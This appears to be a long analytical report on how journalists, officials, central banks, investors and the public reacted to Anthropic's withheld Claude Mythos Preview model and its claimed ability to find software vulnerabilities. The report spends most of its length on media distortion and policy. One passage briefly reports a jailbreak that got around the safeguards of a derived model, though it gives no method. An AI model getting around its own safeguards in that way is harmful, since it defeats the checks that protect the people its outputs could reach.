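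Friedman started from the same claim about software flaws as Anthropic but proposed a different remedy. Anthropic had written that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI. Friedman and Mundie thought the United States and China would have to work together, because criminals with such a tool would threaten both. Friedman compared the moment to the start of nuclear non-proliferation.

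Newspapers that reprinted the column gave it headlines stronger than its text. The San Juan Daily Star, in Puerto Rico, ran it on 10 April as *Anthropic's restraint is a terrifying warning sign* (Friedman, 2026). The Nightly, an Australian site, began its headline with *Anthropic has released a new AI model, Claude Mythos Preview* (Friedman, 2026) and added that the model "could be catastrophic". Neither "terrifying" nor "catastrophic" appears in The Nightly's text of the column. Readers who saw only The Nightly's headline could also have thought the model was on sale.

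### When the meetings became the story

Within three days of the announcement, American officials had called in the heads of the largest banks. Fortune (2026) reported this on 10 April and wrote in its headline that the AI that had found "27-year-old vulnerabilities" had "just forced an emergency meeting with every major Wall Street CEO". Anthropic had described only one flaw of that age, in OpenBSD, which let an attacker crash a machine but not take it over. The officials had themselves decided to hold the meeting.

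The meeting gave readers a reason to believe the claim that had prompted it, and believing it was reasonable if the officials had private evidence. But if the officials had mostly read the same announcement as everyone else, the reports were repeating Anthropic's claim with the government's authority added. Readers in April could not tell whether the officials had such evidence. Three days later Fortune published a calmer article, whose headline mentioned "panic" over Mythos but also an industry veteran's view that the real problem was fixing flaws, not finding them.

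By mid-April, the fear had reached people outside the technology industry. In *Anthropic's Mythos is a wake-up call for AI*, published by Semafor on 15 April, Albergotti (2026) wrote that the model had "clearly struck fear" into people at a Washington conference where he had been listening to leaders from other industries. He thought the new models were a step up in capability. This is one editor's impression of a few conversations, but it fits with the attention bank executives and officials had given the subject the previous week.

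Bloomberg's editorial of 24 April, *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026), praised Anthropic for withholding the model, briefing the government and working with other firms on patches. Naughton (2026) called the model a "bombshell" the same day in *Anthropic's Mythos AI heralds a new era of cybersecurity warfare*. Both pieces described it as a "world-class hacker".

### What became of the "thousands"

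Anthropic itself had published two versions of its best-known claim. At the top of the Project Glasswing page, it wrote that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, "including some in" every major operating system and browser. Further down, it wrote of thousands of zero-days, "many of them critical", in every major operating system and browser, "along with a range of other important pieces of software". The first version means only that each system and browser had at least one serious flaw, while the second can be read to mean that each had a great many.

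Some of the shorter versions may therefore come from the company's own text rather than careless editing. One is in Ground News' *What do we know about Anthropic's Mythos amid rising concerns?*, a summary of an explainer that circulated in April. Other changes can't be explained this way. Chabria's Los Angeles Times column *Wipe out a 'civilization'?*, published in the week of the announcement, described the flaws as break-ins. By 29 April, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) left out the flaws and listed an unnamed model's power as one of "Six facts. No hyperbole." After the first month of Project Glasswing, HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* reported the partners' new, higher total under a headline about AI agents escaping control, although the project was for finding software flaws.

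| Date (2026) | Text | How the claim appeared | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic, opening of the page | Thousands of high-severity flaws, "including some in" every major system and browser | Starting point |
| 7 April | Anthropic, further down | Thousands of zero-days, "many of them critical", in every major system and browser | Loses "some"; adds other software |
| By 8 April | Friedman | Anthropic's sentence, and flaws in "virtually all" of the most popular software | Keeps the quotation; adds power grids and children |
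| Same week | Chabria | Able to hack "just about any computer system, no matter how secure" | Loses the number; adds break-ins within days or hours |
| 10 April | Fortune | "27-year-old vulnerabilities no human ever caught before" | Replaces the number with an age; one old flaw becomes several |
| April | Ground News | "1,000s of flaws in major operating systems and browsers" | Loses "some" and, in this line, Anthropic's name |
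| 24 April | Bloomberg | Anthropic's opening sentence, with "the company says" | Keeps the wording and the attribution |
| 24 April | Naughton's subheading | Chinks in the armour of "every major operating system and web browser" | Loses the number; keeps "every" |
| 29 April | Axios | A model "so powerful that its maker won't release it" | Loses the flaws, the hacking and the model's name |
| After the first month | HotHardware | More than 10,000 high- and critical-severity zero-days | Larger number, from partners' searches |

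Chabria's version is the furthest from the evidence. Anthropic's system card concluded that the model could attack at least small company networks with weak security, whereas "no matter how secure" includes the best-defended targets. The phrase resembles a strong claim in the technical report, where Carlini and colleagues wrote that Mythos Preview could find and then exploit zero-days in every major operating system and browser "when directed by a user to do so". But a browser exploit works on someone who visits a malicious page with that browser, and a well-defended organisation has other barriers behind the browser.

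These ten entries are examples, not a random sample, so they don't show how common each kind of change was. Reporters could still easily quote Anthropic's exact words two and a half weeks later, as Bloomberg did.

### The first doubts

A sceptical account appeared within a day. On 8 April, Marcus wrote in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* that Friedman had "panicked" and that the model was "probably not as bad as they say". He quoted a friend in cybersecurity who thought it "smells overhyped" but did not doubt some of the results, and wanted to know under what conditions the model had found the flaws and how much people had helped. Marcus said he had not used the model. He also credited Anthropic with restraint and thought the episode strengthened the case for government oversight.

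The same week, in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch*, Jon Martindale, unlike Friedman, traced the "thousands" to the 198 reports that people had reviewed. He also noticed that Anthropic had not rated the FFmpeg flaw critical. But he made mistakes that understated the model's results. He wrote that the model had been unable to exploit any of its Linux findings, although one of Anthropic's main examples was a working exploit that chained Linux flaws. He also compared the "thousands" with the ten full takeovers in a benchmark of open-source programs, a separate exercise that could not confirm or refute the larger number.

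The most thorough reply to Friedman came the following week from Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology and attention. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, Newport reported that people frightened by the column tended to think AI had only just learned to find and exploit flaws. He pointed to a 2024 test in which GPT-4 exploited 87% of the known vulnerabilities it was given. Anthropic had also used nearly the same language about its previous model, Opus 4.6, claiming that it had found more than 500 zero-days. Newport considered the new model's higher score on CyberGym, which tests the ability to reproduce known flaws, solid progress but no "nightmarish leap".

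Newport was right that the ability was not new, and readers of Friedman's column could easily have missed that. Newport's benchmark comparison is less convincing. A rise from 66.6% to 83.1% halves the share of failed tasks, from about 33% to 17%. The benchmark also measures how well models reproduce known flaws, while Anthropic claimed the largest improvement in building exploits.

Newport also relied on evidence that small models had found the same flaws. One of his readers pointed out that he had presented a statement by the head of Hugging Face and an experiment by Stanislav Fort as separate findings, when the statement was describing the experiment. The reader also noted how much help Fort had given the small models. Newport had repeated a claim without its conditions, as he had criticized the coverage of Mythos for doing.

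Newport concluded that readers should "almost entirely discount" what AI companies claim until someone independent can check it. Following this rule would have protected people from Friedman's version, but it would also have led them to dismiss Anthropic's claim that the model was unusually good at building exploits, which independent tests later supported. Newspaper readers can usually wait for such tests, but banks sometimes can't.

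### The corrections in May

CNBC published a corrective piece on 8 May that used the word "hysteria" for the reaction. Reuters began its 20 May analysis by saying that early fears of much more hacking "are looking overstated". The headline, *Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (Reuters, 2026), left out "looking", so the correction was also more certain in the headline than in the text.

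The practitioners Reuters interviewed mostly agreed that the model was better than earlier ones. Isaac Evans, who runs the code-scanning company Semgrep, called it "a real technical advance". But he thought the response of policymakers "is not substantiated by what we actually know" about how the model's abilities would translate to real attacks.

In a Reuters article about excessive fear, an experienced vulnerability researcher with early access, who was not named, said that people had been using AI to find more bugs than they could deal with "for months if not years". The hard part was confirming the flaws, deciding which mattered, and fixing them without breaking anything. But the researcher also gave a reason for some concern, saying that Mythos Preview lowered the barrier to entry because it could find more with a weaker prompt, while older models needed detailed instructions.

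Anthony Grieco, Cisco's chief security and trust officer, valued the model for scanning large amounts of code quickly and helping experienced staff reduce false alarms. He compared an organisation without the right computing power and supporting software to a cyclist in a Formula One car, who might drive it in a straight line but would not get the most out of it. Cisco was a launch partner in Project Glasswing, so it had an interest in the project's success. Nick Adam of the financial company State Street, speaking on a panel, agreed that these technical demands limited who could use such a model but expected people to solve the problem "pretty quickly".

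Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cyber official now at the security company Halcyon, said attackers had become very good without AI and most threats still did not depend on it. She said some attacks using ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, took less than an hour. If she is right, a better model changes less for attackers than the headlines implied, but slow defenders are at risk with or without it.

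These practitioners therefore disagreed with worried officials mostly about speed. The practitioners thought that finding flaws was only the start of an attack and that the field would have some time to adjust. Reuters had no figures on attacks to support this, and the same article reported that Google had detected a major criminal group using AI to find an unknown flaw and plan mass exploitation. Mosk's later count of exploited flaws fits the calmer view, though it could not rule out a moderate rise.

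### Did the corrections reach the same readers?

Nobody has published data that would answer this. Answering it would require either records of what the same people read, from the first stories to the later ones, or a survey of which articles people saw and what they now believe.

There is only weak evidence of how far the alarm and the correction each spread. Friedman's column appeared in the New York Times, where Newport assumed it had millions of readers, and then in at least two other outlets. The correction could also have travelled widely, because Reuters is a wire service and outlets including The Star in Malaysia carried its analysis. But it came six weeks after the announcement, when people who had read only the first stories may have stopped following the subject. One of Newport's commenters, who works in IT, wrote that he was sending the article to colleagues who had asked him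 about Anthropic's claims, but one such reader is not evidence that corrections spread this way.

By June the New York Times had published an opinion piece by Newport, according to the blog post *Newport is also the guy who suggested that Anthropic deserved the Nobel* (West Coast Stat Views, 2026), so some of Friedman's readers may have come across a sceptic in the same paper. However, the piece was about a later Anthropic report on AI systems designing their successors, not about hacking.

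### What researchers have counted

As of early October 2026, no study appears to have measured press coverage of Mythos Preview, so any claim about how alarmed the press was depends on selected articles. Researchers have measured coverage of two related subjects, hacking and AI.

In *Understanding patterns of cyber conflict coverage in media*, Maschmeyer and Smeets summarise a statistical study they did with Makridis of which cyber operations get attention. They collected security companies' reports on hacking operations and counted the news stories about each one. They open with The Mask, a hacking group that had been spying on governments and energy companies since at least 2007. In 2014 the Russian security company Kaspersky called it the most advanced campaign in the world, but few journalists covered it. Olympic Destroyer, an attack that disrupted the 2018 Olympics, led to more than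 2,000 stories.

As the researchers expected, destructive attacks attracted more coverage than spying, but the difference was not statistically significant. Operations against military or financial targets got less coverage, and operations attributed to Russia, China, Iran or North Korea got no more than others. The clearest predictor of coverage was the use of zero-day exploits, which journalists can easily recognise as a sign of sophistication. Together, these characteristics explained only a limited part of the variation in coverage.

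In that study, zero-days were the feature that most reliably attracted coverage. This may help explain why newspapers reported Mythos Preview, which finds thousands of them, so prominently when AI had been finding bugs for some time. The study was about operations that hackers had carried out, though, and the press might treat a capability with no victims differently. Maschmeyer and Smeets also describe a "double bias", in which security companies choose what to publish and the media then choose the stories their audiences will like. In April, the first stage was even more selective because nearly all the evidence came from one company.

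European coverage is distorted in a different way. According to EuRepoC's *EU Media Reporting Tracker*, attacks that flood a website with traffic made up 30% of the cyber incidents that media in nine EU countries reported since January 2023, but only 15% of the incidents in its database. Such attacks are usually simple. This result is compatible with Maschmeyer and Smeets's, because EuRepoC measures which incidents get reported at all, while they count how many stories each operation gets. Both results suggest that the amount of coverage is a poor measure of harm.

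The most relevant count for AI is in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025). The researchers searched for English-language articles that mentioned any of 40 AI-related terms, published between January 2022 and October 2024 by outlets in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, and retrieved 31,252. The language model GPT-4o picked out the 20,935 that described an effect of AI on people or society, summarised the harmful effects, and sorted them into the categories of an existing catalogue of AI risks. It was good at picking out the relevant articles, scoring 0.82 out of 1 for accuracy on 300 articles that the researchers had labelled themselves.

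Socioeconomic and environmental risks were the most common category overall. Right-leaning American outlets gave most prominence to malicious actors and misuse, the category closest to hacking, while left-leaning ones emphasised socioeconomic and environmental harm. So before Mythos Preview, how much a reader heard about criminals using AI depended partly on which outlets they read. The researchers could retrieve only 17.5% of the articles they identified, partly because many were behind paywalls. A similar study of Mythos coverage could easily miss Friedman's original column and find only the free reprints, which had stronger headlines.

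*The Many Morals of AI* (2026) reports that North American news about AI emphasises caution more than news elsewhere does, but that much of the difference disappears after accounting for the general negativity of the region's journalism. Some of the negative tone in American articles about Mythos Preview may therefore reflect how American outlets cover most subjects. If so, American readers would learn less from an article's frightening tone than from its specific figures.

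*Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) draws on an analysis of millions of newspaper articles and social media posts about AI from 2018 to 2024 and interviews with 57 people who work in the field. It identifies three debates, including one over whether an AI system is a passive tool or something like a human mind. Much of the Mythos coverage leaned towards the second view. Bloomberg and Naughton wrote of a hacker, Chabria called the model a "super-brain", and in Fortune's headline the AI itself forced a meeting. Describing the model as an attacker makes it easy to forget that someone has to choose a target and get access to it.

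### The case for the press

Reporters in April faced an unusually difficult story. Hardly anyone outside the project could run the model, and Carlini and colleagues admitted that withholding details of unpatched flaws made some of the company's claims "difficult to verify". Hundreds of pages of technical material came out on the same day as the announcement, when editors wanted a story at once. The first independent test results, from Britain, came about a week later, and evidence from defenders took much longer.

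Officials also treated the claim as urgent. When the people responsible for the banking system call an emergency meeting, journalists have to report it, and their reports will alarm people however carefully they write them. Ignoring the announcement would also have been risky. Reuters reported that banks were fixing scores of weaknesses by mid-May, and a security manager who had heard nothing in April would have started later.

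Much of the news reporting, including that of the New York Times and Bloomberg, attributed the claim to Anthropic. The boldest additions came from headlines and from columnists, whose job is to interpret. It is hard to blame the press for inventing the alarm, since Anthropic had written that the fallout "could be severe" for economies, public safety and national security.

For these reasons, reporters could not verify the "thousands", but Friedman still told readers little about how Anthropic had arrived at that number. A sentence or two would have been enough to mention the 198 checked reports, the fix rate of under 1% and the missing browser sandbox in the Firefox test, all of which were in public documents on 7 April. Tom's Hardware found the number of checked reports within days.

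## How did governments, central banks and investors react?

The best-known official reaction to Claude Mythos Preview was a private half-hour meeting between two American officials and seven bankers. None of the press accounts quotes anything said there, but people soon cited the meeting itself as a reason to take the model seriously.

### Half an hour at the Treasury

Jerome Powell, who chaired the Federal Reserve, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the chief executives of Bank of America, Wells Fargo, Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, BNY and State Street. The Fed's *Chair Powell's calendar* (2026) lists the meeting at the Treasury from 8:00 to 8:30 a.m. on Tuesday 7 April, the day of Anthropic's announcement, but gives no topic.

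The public learned of the meeting two days later from Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026), which cited people who asked not to be named. They said the officials wanted to make sure that banks knew about possible risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase, the only bank among the launch partners in Project Glasswing, could not attend.

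Reuters and CBS News then found their own sources, though some may have been the same people. According to Reuters' *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026), Kevin Hassett, the White House's national economic adviser, confirmed on Fox News that the meeting took place.

Bloomberg called the meeting "urgent" and said the officials had arranged it at short notice. Hassett stressed that the bankers were in Washington anyway. According to OODA Loop's summary of CNBC's account, the chief executives had come for a board meeting of the Financial Services Forum, which represents the biggest lenders, and received the invitation to the Treasury early that week. Both descriptions can be true, but Hassett's makes the meeting look like a matter of convenience rather than an emergency.

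Bessent played down his meeting with the bankers but said that cyber risk had grown. When an interviewer suggested on 13 April that he had brought the bankers in to sound the alarm, he replied that "it got overdramatized", according to the transcript in Semafor's *Bessent* (2026). He said he had wanted to talk about cybersecurity and hear their thoughts. Asked what worried him, he defined risk as probability and severity, and said that both had got worse in cybersecurity.

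Neither Reuters nor Bloomberg reported any new rule or demand. Bloomberg noted that regulators already require banks to hold some capital against cyberattacks and other operational failures. Raising that requirement would have cost the banks money, so it would have been a stronger sign of official concern than a conversation.

### How a meeting becomes a warning

In the terms of Kasperson and colleagues, the Treasury had become a station that passed on and strengthened Anthropic's message. The headline of Moneywise's *Scott Bessent calls emergency meeting with bank CEOs over AI* also described the technology as "AI that could crash the financial system". Bloomberg had pointed out that none of Anthropic's examples concerned a financial institution specifically. The closest was a browser attack that let a hacker's website read data from another site, such as the visitor's bank. That could badly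 hurt a bank's customers, but it is much less serious than a financial crash.

Law firms also read the meeting as a signal. Stephenson Harwood found it striking because central banks "do not usually convene emergency discussions because of a single AI model". Sullivan & Cromwell told clients that the meeting was "undoubtedly a reflection" of Anthropic's earlier talks with the government. Its advice included investing in threat detection, which is probably worthwhile whatever the model could do.

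The meeting was weaker evidence of danger than it seemed to outsiders. The bankers were already in town, so it was easy to arrange, and an easy precaution, like a tornado warning, makes sense even if the danger is quite unlikely.

Suppose, for illustration, that officials would hold such a meeting 90% of the time if the threat were serious and 60% of the time if the company had exaggerated. Someone who had thought the two equally likely should then, on news of the meeting, raise their estimate of the chance of a serious threat only from 50% to 60% (0.45 divided by 0.75).

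The officials' reaction is somewhat more informative because the administration was in a dispute with Anthropic at the time, so officials who disliked the company had a reason to dismiss its claims. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company was fighting the label in court. Some of Bloomberg's sources said Powell's presence showed that the concern was about the whole financial system, not the dispute.

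David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, is a similar case. Fortune (2026) reported that, on the podcast he co-hosts with other technology investors, he asked whether the warning was part of Anthropic's "Chicken Little routine" but said people should "take this seriously". He may have had political or commercial reasons for saying so, but he didn't say it out of loyalty to Anthropic.

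### What officials knew before the public

Officials were acting on something they had learned earlier, because the meeting was set for eight in the morning on 7 April, too early for them to have arranged it after studying the hundreds of pages that Anthropic published that day.

Anthropic briefed senior officials and important figures in industry before releasing Mythos, according to one of Reuters' sources. The company said it had been discussing the model's "offensive and defensive cyber capabilities" with the government. Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026), citing CNBC, reported that Vice President JD Vance and Bessent had questioned technology chiefs on a call a week before the release about the security of AI models and how to respond to cyberattacks. Dario Amodei of Anthropic was on the call, along with the heads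 of OpenAI, Alphabet, Microsoft and the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike.

In May, TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* reported that Mythos had triggered such a call. If it was the call CNBC described, Anthropic's announcement came a week after it and cannot have been the trigger. The trigger could have been the private briefings or the leaked draft, which Fortune reported on 26 March.

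So American officials had earlier and perhaps more detailed information than the public, but nothing in these reports suggests that an American agency had run its own tests of the model before the meeting with the bankers. The meeting is good evidence that Anthropic had persuaded the officials to act, but weaker evidence that it had described the model accurately.

According to City AM's *Bank of England*, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said within days of the announcement that the government's AI Security Institute had found Mythos to be the "most capable" model it had tested. The institute published its detailed results soon afterwards, so for a few days the public had the government's conclusion without the evidence for it.

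Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) complained that the public had been given "remarkably little" to judge Anthropic's decision by, and compared what Anthropic had shown to a highlight reel. Officials had good reasons to keep quiet about unpatched flaws, but the Treasury could still have said whether its warning was based on its own tests or on Anthropic's briefing.

Some evidence had been public all along, and Meserole gave Congress examples in June. In a US government challenge in 2024, an AI-based system found and patched a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database. By the summer of 2025, a Google system had found roughly 20 zero-days. In early 2025, researchers predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from roughly 60% to 87% by early 2026, and Mythos Preview scored 93%.

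This shows that officials had ample warning that something like Mythos was coming, but it is weaker evidence that the model brought no jump. SWE-bench Verified measures programming, and its scores cannot go above 100%, so even a large improvement would look small on it. On the AI Security Institute's hacking tasks, Mythos Preview did much better than the trend predicted. Meserole wanted the government to strengthen existing information channels instead of building new ones, and his industry body runs one of them.

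### Central banks after the Treasury meeting

Canada's finance ministry, central bank and largest lenders met on Friday 10 April to discuss cybersecurity, with Mythos on the agenda. The following Tuesday, Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, said at Columbia University in New York that the war in the Gulf might have seemed the latest challenge until news came "last Friday" that Anthropic might have "found a way to crack the whole cyber risk world open".

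Anthropic had made its announcement on a Tuesday. The Friday Bailey mentioned was the day after Bloomberg revealed the Treasury meeting. This is only a hint that the American reaction may have made more of an impression on him than the announcement did, because he was unsure of the day ("I think it was last Friday").

Nearly every account repeated Bailey's vivid phrase, but the rest of his remarks were cautious. He said regulators wanted to "work out what this actually means", and he asked to what extent the model could find exploitable flaws in other systems (Schomberg and Bruce, 2026, *BoEs Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model*, Reuters). Most of the event was about the independence of central banks. City AM reported that Bailey had suggested the model threatened the global economy as much as the war with Iran did, but in the words it quoted, he mentioned one challenge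 after the other without comparing their size.

By 17 April, concern about the model was dominating discussions among finance ministers, central bankers and regulators at the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and World Bank in Washington, according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026). Bailey, who also chairs the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, called it "a very serious challenge for all of us".

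Powell's meetings that week show how quickly concern could travel between officials. On 15 April he met Bailey and Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank. The next day he met the governor of the Bank of Korea, and Singapore's deputy prime minister with staff from the Monetary Authority of Singapore. His calendar doesn't show whether they discussed Mythos, and they may have talked about the war instead. But the meetings gave officials in Europe and Asia a chance to hear the American view directly, without waiting for test results.

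### Alarm, assessment and reassurance

Official and semi-official statements in the following months took three quite different tones.

The most alarming reaction came from former officials. In the week after the announcement, the Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute and OWASP, which train security staff or write guidance for them, published a joint report. Its contributors included Jen Easterly, who had criticized Anthropic's GTG-1002 report for leaving out so much, and Rob Joyce and Chris Inglis, who had held senior cyber posts in the American government. They predicted that organisations were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term, because attackers can adopt AI without the caution and bureaucracy of a large company, according to CyberScoop's *Here's how cyber heavyweights in the US and UK are dealing with* Claude Mythos. They advised organisations to use AI in their own defence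 sooner and to rewrite their plans for responding to attacks.

The reasoning behind that forecast is that patching is slow, and defenders have to test each patch before installing it. Mosk later found no rise in the number of exploited flaws at the firms he studied, so his data give the forecast little support so far. But those firms are some of the best-staffed software companies in the world, and his data do not show what happened to their customers.

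The AI Security Institute was more measured, and set out the limits of its tests along with the results. Its advice to install updates, control access and keep logs would have been useful even if Mythos had turned out to be weak. CyberScoop still misreported the results, saying that the model had completed an average of 24 of the 32 steps in three of its ten attempts. It had completed all 32 in those three, so the error made the model look weaker than it was.

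By July the Bank of England was writing in a similar way. Its *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*, who chairs the House of Commons Treasury Committee, cited the institute's tests of GPT-5.5. It also explained that better general ability helps with hacking, because a model that can write code, use tools, recover from its own errors and keep going through a long task is also better at finding and exploiting flaws. This explanation is less memorable than "crack the whole cyber risk world open", but a member of parliament could check it.

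Bloomberg's *UK Banks 'Prepared' for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026) reported that a group convened by the Bank, which includes major financial institutions, concluded after a meeting on 22 April that the industry was "prepared". Eight days earlier, Bailey had said that regulators were still working out what the model meant. The group's statement may have been true, since banks do prepare for cyberattacks in general. But it is hard to be sure of being ready for a threat whose extent is still unknown, and an industry's statement about its own readiness needs outside support.

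In July, Bailey (2026) replied in *Letter from the Governor to the Daily Mail* to a writer who had called the Bank's cyber defences unsophisticated. He agreed that the writer was right to draw attention to the seriousness of frontier AI, but called the remark about the Bank "totally wrong, unfounded and dangerous". He added that, for security reasons, the Bank does not discuss its defences in detail, so readers had to rely on his word, much as they had relied on Anthropic's in April.

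Bailey's tone varied. At the end of August he told the G20, the group of large economies, that the risks of frontier AI "will not respect national borders" (Fitzgerald, 2026, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*). A governor may have good reasons to warn other governments while reassuring depositors, because he wants governments to act without causing depositors to panic. But the public hears both messages and may not notice that they were meant for different people.

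### New rules on release

Before Mythos, the Trump administration had taken a light-touch approach to AI. In April it claimed some control over the model, when Hassett said on Fox News that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic had presented the decision as its own.

In late May it was still unclear who decided on access to the model. Bailey said in an interview, Reuters reported, that British banks did not yet have access, although Anthropic was willing to share the model on a trial basis. He said access had become "somewhat caught up in the process with the U.S. administration" and that he could not explain why the process differed from one company to another.

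On 2 June the White House published an executive order. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), the order created a clearinghouse to coordinate federal screening of selected frontier models for up to 30 days before their release. The Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, also describes how access changed over the next ten days:

- On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model built on Mythos. When a request touched on hacking or another risky subject, an older model answered instead.
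- Users saw a notice when this happened, except when the software suspected distillation, the practice of training a smaller model on a larger one's output. After researchers objected to the silent switch, Anthropic apologized and made it visible on 11 June.
- On 12 June Amazon told White House officials about a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. The government then barred all foreign nationals from Fable and Mythos. Anthropic found the rule too complicated to apply and withdrew both models for everyone.

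The June order had much greater consequences than the April meeting because it took two products off the market, which in principle makes it better evidence that officials were worried. But the Stimson Center points out that the government had recently clashed with Anthropic over military uses of Claude, so the order could also have been a way to punish the company. Outsiders can't easily tell which motive was behind it, since either could have led to the same order.

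### Does restricting access make anyone safer?

The Stimson Center argues that restricting access to the strongest models helps only for a short time and does more harm in the long term. It cites the researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by six to nine months, after which anyone can download an equivalent. It says the restrictions leave a few companies and agencies to decide who may use the strongest tools. They also show other countries that Washington can cut them off, which may drive them to Chinese models. The center would rather put the money and attention into patching and better defences, and notes that the administration had proposed cutting $700 million from CISA, the federal cyber defence agency, for 2027.

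The evidence partly supports this. For example, a restriction left British banks without access in May, although they were defenders and not in a hostile country. Mosk makes the related point that Project Glasswing's rules, though written by a company, allocated a strategic technology along geopolitical lines, as an export control does.

The claim that restrictions take money from defence is weaker. A government can restrict access and fund patching at the same time, or do neither. The administration proposed its cuts to CISA as a separate decision, and the paper does not show that anyone moved funds from patching to access control.

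The case for restriction depends on what defenders do with the head start. At the rate Mosk estimated, the 13 Glasswing firms would disclose about 2,800 extra flaws in six months. If users installed the fixes, an attacker with a similar model could no longer exploit those flaws. Restricted access accounts for only some of the extra disclosures, because public models also contributed to the rise. Still, a few months matter a good deal if defenders use them, and the Stimson Center concedes that a temporary restriction "may have been the right choice" for a first model of this kind.

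The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because "restricting access" covers two different policies. Project Glasswing gave the model to selected defenders before anyone else. The June export controls took it away from foreign defenders and, in practice, from American ones as well. The argument for giving defenders a head start supports Project Glasswing but counts against the export controls, since defenders gain nothing from a model they cannot use. Neither policy does much to help organisations that patch late, and the Stimson Center's advice seems right for them.

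### What share prices can show

Investors had to judge the model with even less evidence than officials. On 13 April Bessent pointed out that the stock market was higher than on 27 February. The rise shows no sign of general panic over Mythos, but the market is a poor measure of opinion about one AI model because oil prices, the war with Iran and company profits were also moving it.

Economists try to separate such causes with an event study. They first estimate how a company's shares usually move with the market, and then calculate the abnormal return on the day of the news, which is the part that the market does not explain:

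abnormal return = R − (α + β × M)

R is the share's return that day, M is the market's return, and α and β describe the share's usual behaviour. If a security company has a β of 1.2 and an α close to zero, and its shares fall 6% on a day when the market falls 1%, the market explains a fall of 1.2% and the abnormal return is −4.8%. Whether that is unusual depends on how much the share normally moves, and it would mean little for a share that often moves 4% on its own.

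Choosing which day to study is difficult. Investors could already read about the model's alleged abilities on 26 March, so a price change on 7 April could reflect only what was new that day, such as the list of partners and the decision to restrict the model. The report of the Treasury meeting came two days later. A study that treated the whole fortnight as one event would mix the effects of the company's claims with those of the officials' reaction and the war.

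Even a clear fall in the shares of cybersecurity companies would not show that investors feared more attacks. These companies sell protection, and if investors expected a wave of hacking, they would normally expect customers to buy more of it. A fall fits better with the fear that an AI model will do part of the companies' work, such as finding flaws in code, for less money. Comparing different kinds of company would help to tell the two fears apart:

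| Kind of company | If investors fear more attacks | If investors fear competition from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers of tools that find flaws | Shares rise or hold steady | Shares fall most |
| Sellers of monitoring and emergency response | Shares rise | Shares fall less, or not at all |
| Likely victims, such as banks and hospitals | Shares fall | Little change |
| Insurers that cover cyberattacks | Shares fall | Little change |

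Investors might also sell a security company's shares because they think its products will fail against the new attacks, and this would look the same as competition in the first two rows. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks complicate the comparison further because, as launch partners, they had the model before their rivals did. That could have reassured their investors even if the same news frightened the owners of other security companies.

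## Did the public become more afraid of AI-driven hacking?

No published poll shows that Claude Mythos Preview made people more afraid of hacking. Most Americans worried about hacking long before the announcement, and no pollster appears to have asked the same question about AI-driven hacking before and after it. Some pollsters repeated broader questions about AI, and the answers hardly changed between the spring and summer of 2026. Some answers became slightly more negative in September, after several other alarming stories about AI. These polls surveyed only Americans, so they don't show what people thought in Britain or Canada, where officials had also reacted to Mythos.

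### How worried were people already?

In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, the Pearson Institute and the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research polled Americans about hacking that involved their personal information, financial institutions, government agencies or certain utilities. About nine in ten were at least somewhat concerned, and about two-thirds were very or extremely concerned, according to *Poll*, an article in the Malaysian newspaper The Star.

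Later polls asked about AI and got similar answers. The American polling company Verasight ran and sponsored a survey of 1,509 adults in the summer of 2025, and 85% were concerned about cyberattacks using AI (*Americans are concerned about AI-enabled cyberattacks*). Gallup also polled Americans in 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group concerned with technology and national security. Nearly nine in ten thought foreign governments were at least somewhat likely to use AI to attack the United States within 20 years, and 43% thought this very likely, according to Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025). Respondents could have had drone strikes in mind as well as hacking. They agreed less on whether AI would make national security risks better or worse, and men, Republicans and older adults were more hopeful than others.

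A poll question can't show much more fear when so many people already answer "concerned." In Verasight's 2025 poll, about 85% were concerned, 9% were unconcerned and 6% were unfamiliar with the subject. Even if the Mythos announcement had frightened a third of the unconcerned, a remarkable effect for one news story, the concerned share would have risen by only three points. Verasight's margin of error is 3.1 points for answers near 50% and about 2.2 points for answers near 85%. For the difference between two polls with answers near 85%, it is about 3.1 points, so a repeat of the poll could not have distinguished that rise from chance.

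A high total also doesn't show when people go from somewhat worried to very worried. The strength of people's concern has more room to rise, but Verasight changed its question between the two polls that might have shown this. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 51% of 1,690 adults were very concerned, and 39% somewhat concerned, that someone would use AI for major cyberattacks on essential services such as hospitals and the electricity supply. The share with any concern rose from 85% in 2025 to 90% in 2026, while the share choosing the strongest answers fell from 58% (very or extremely concerned) to 51% (very concerned).

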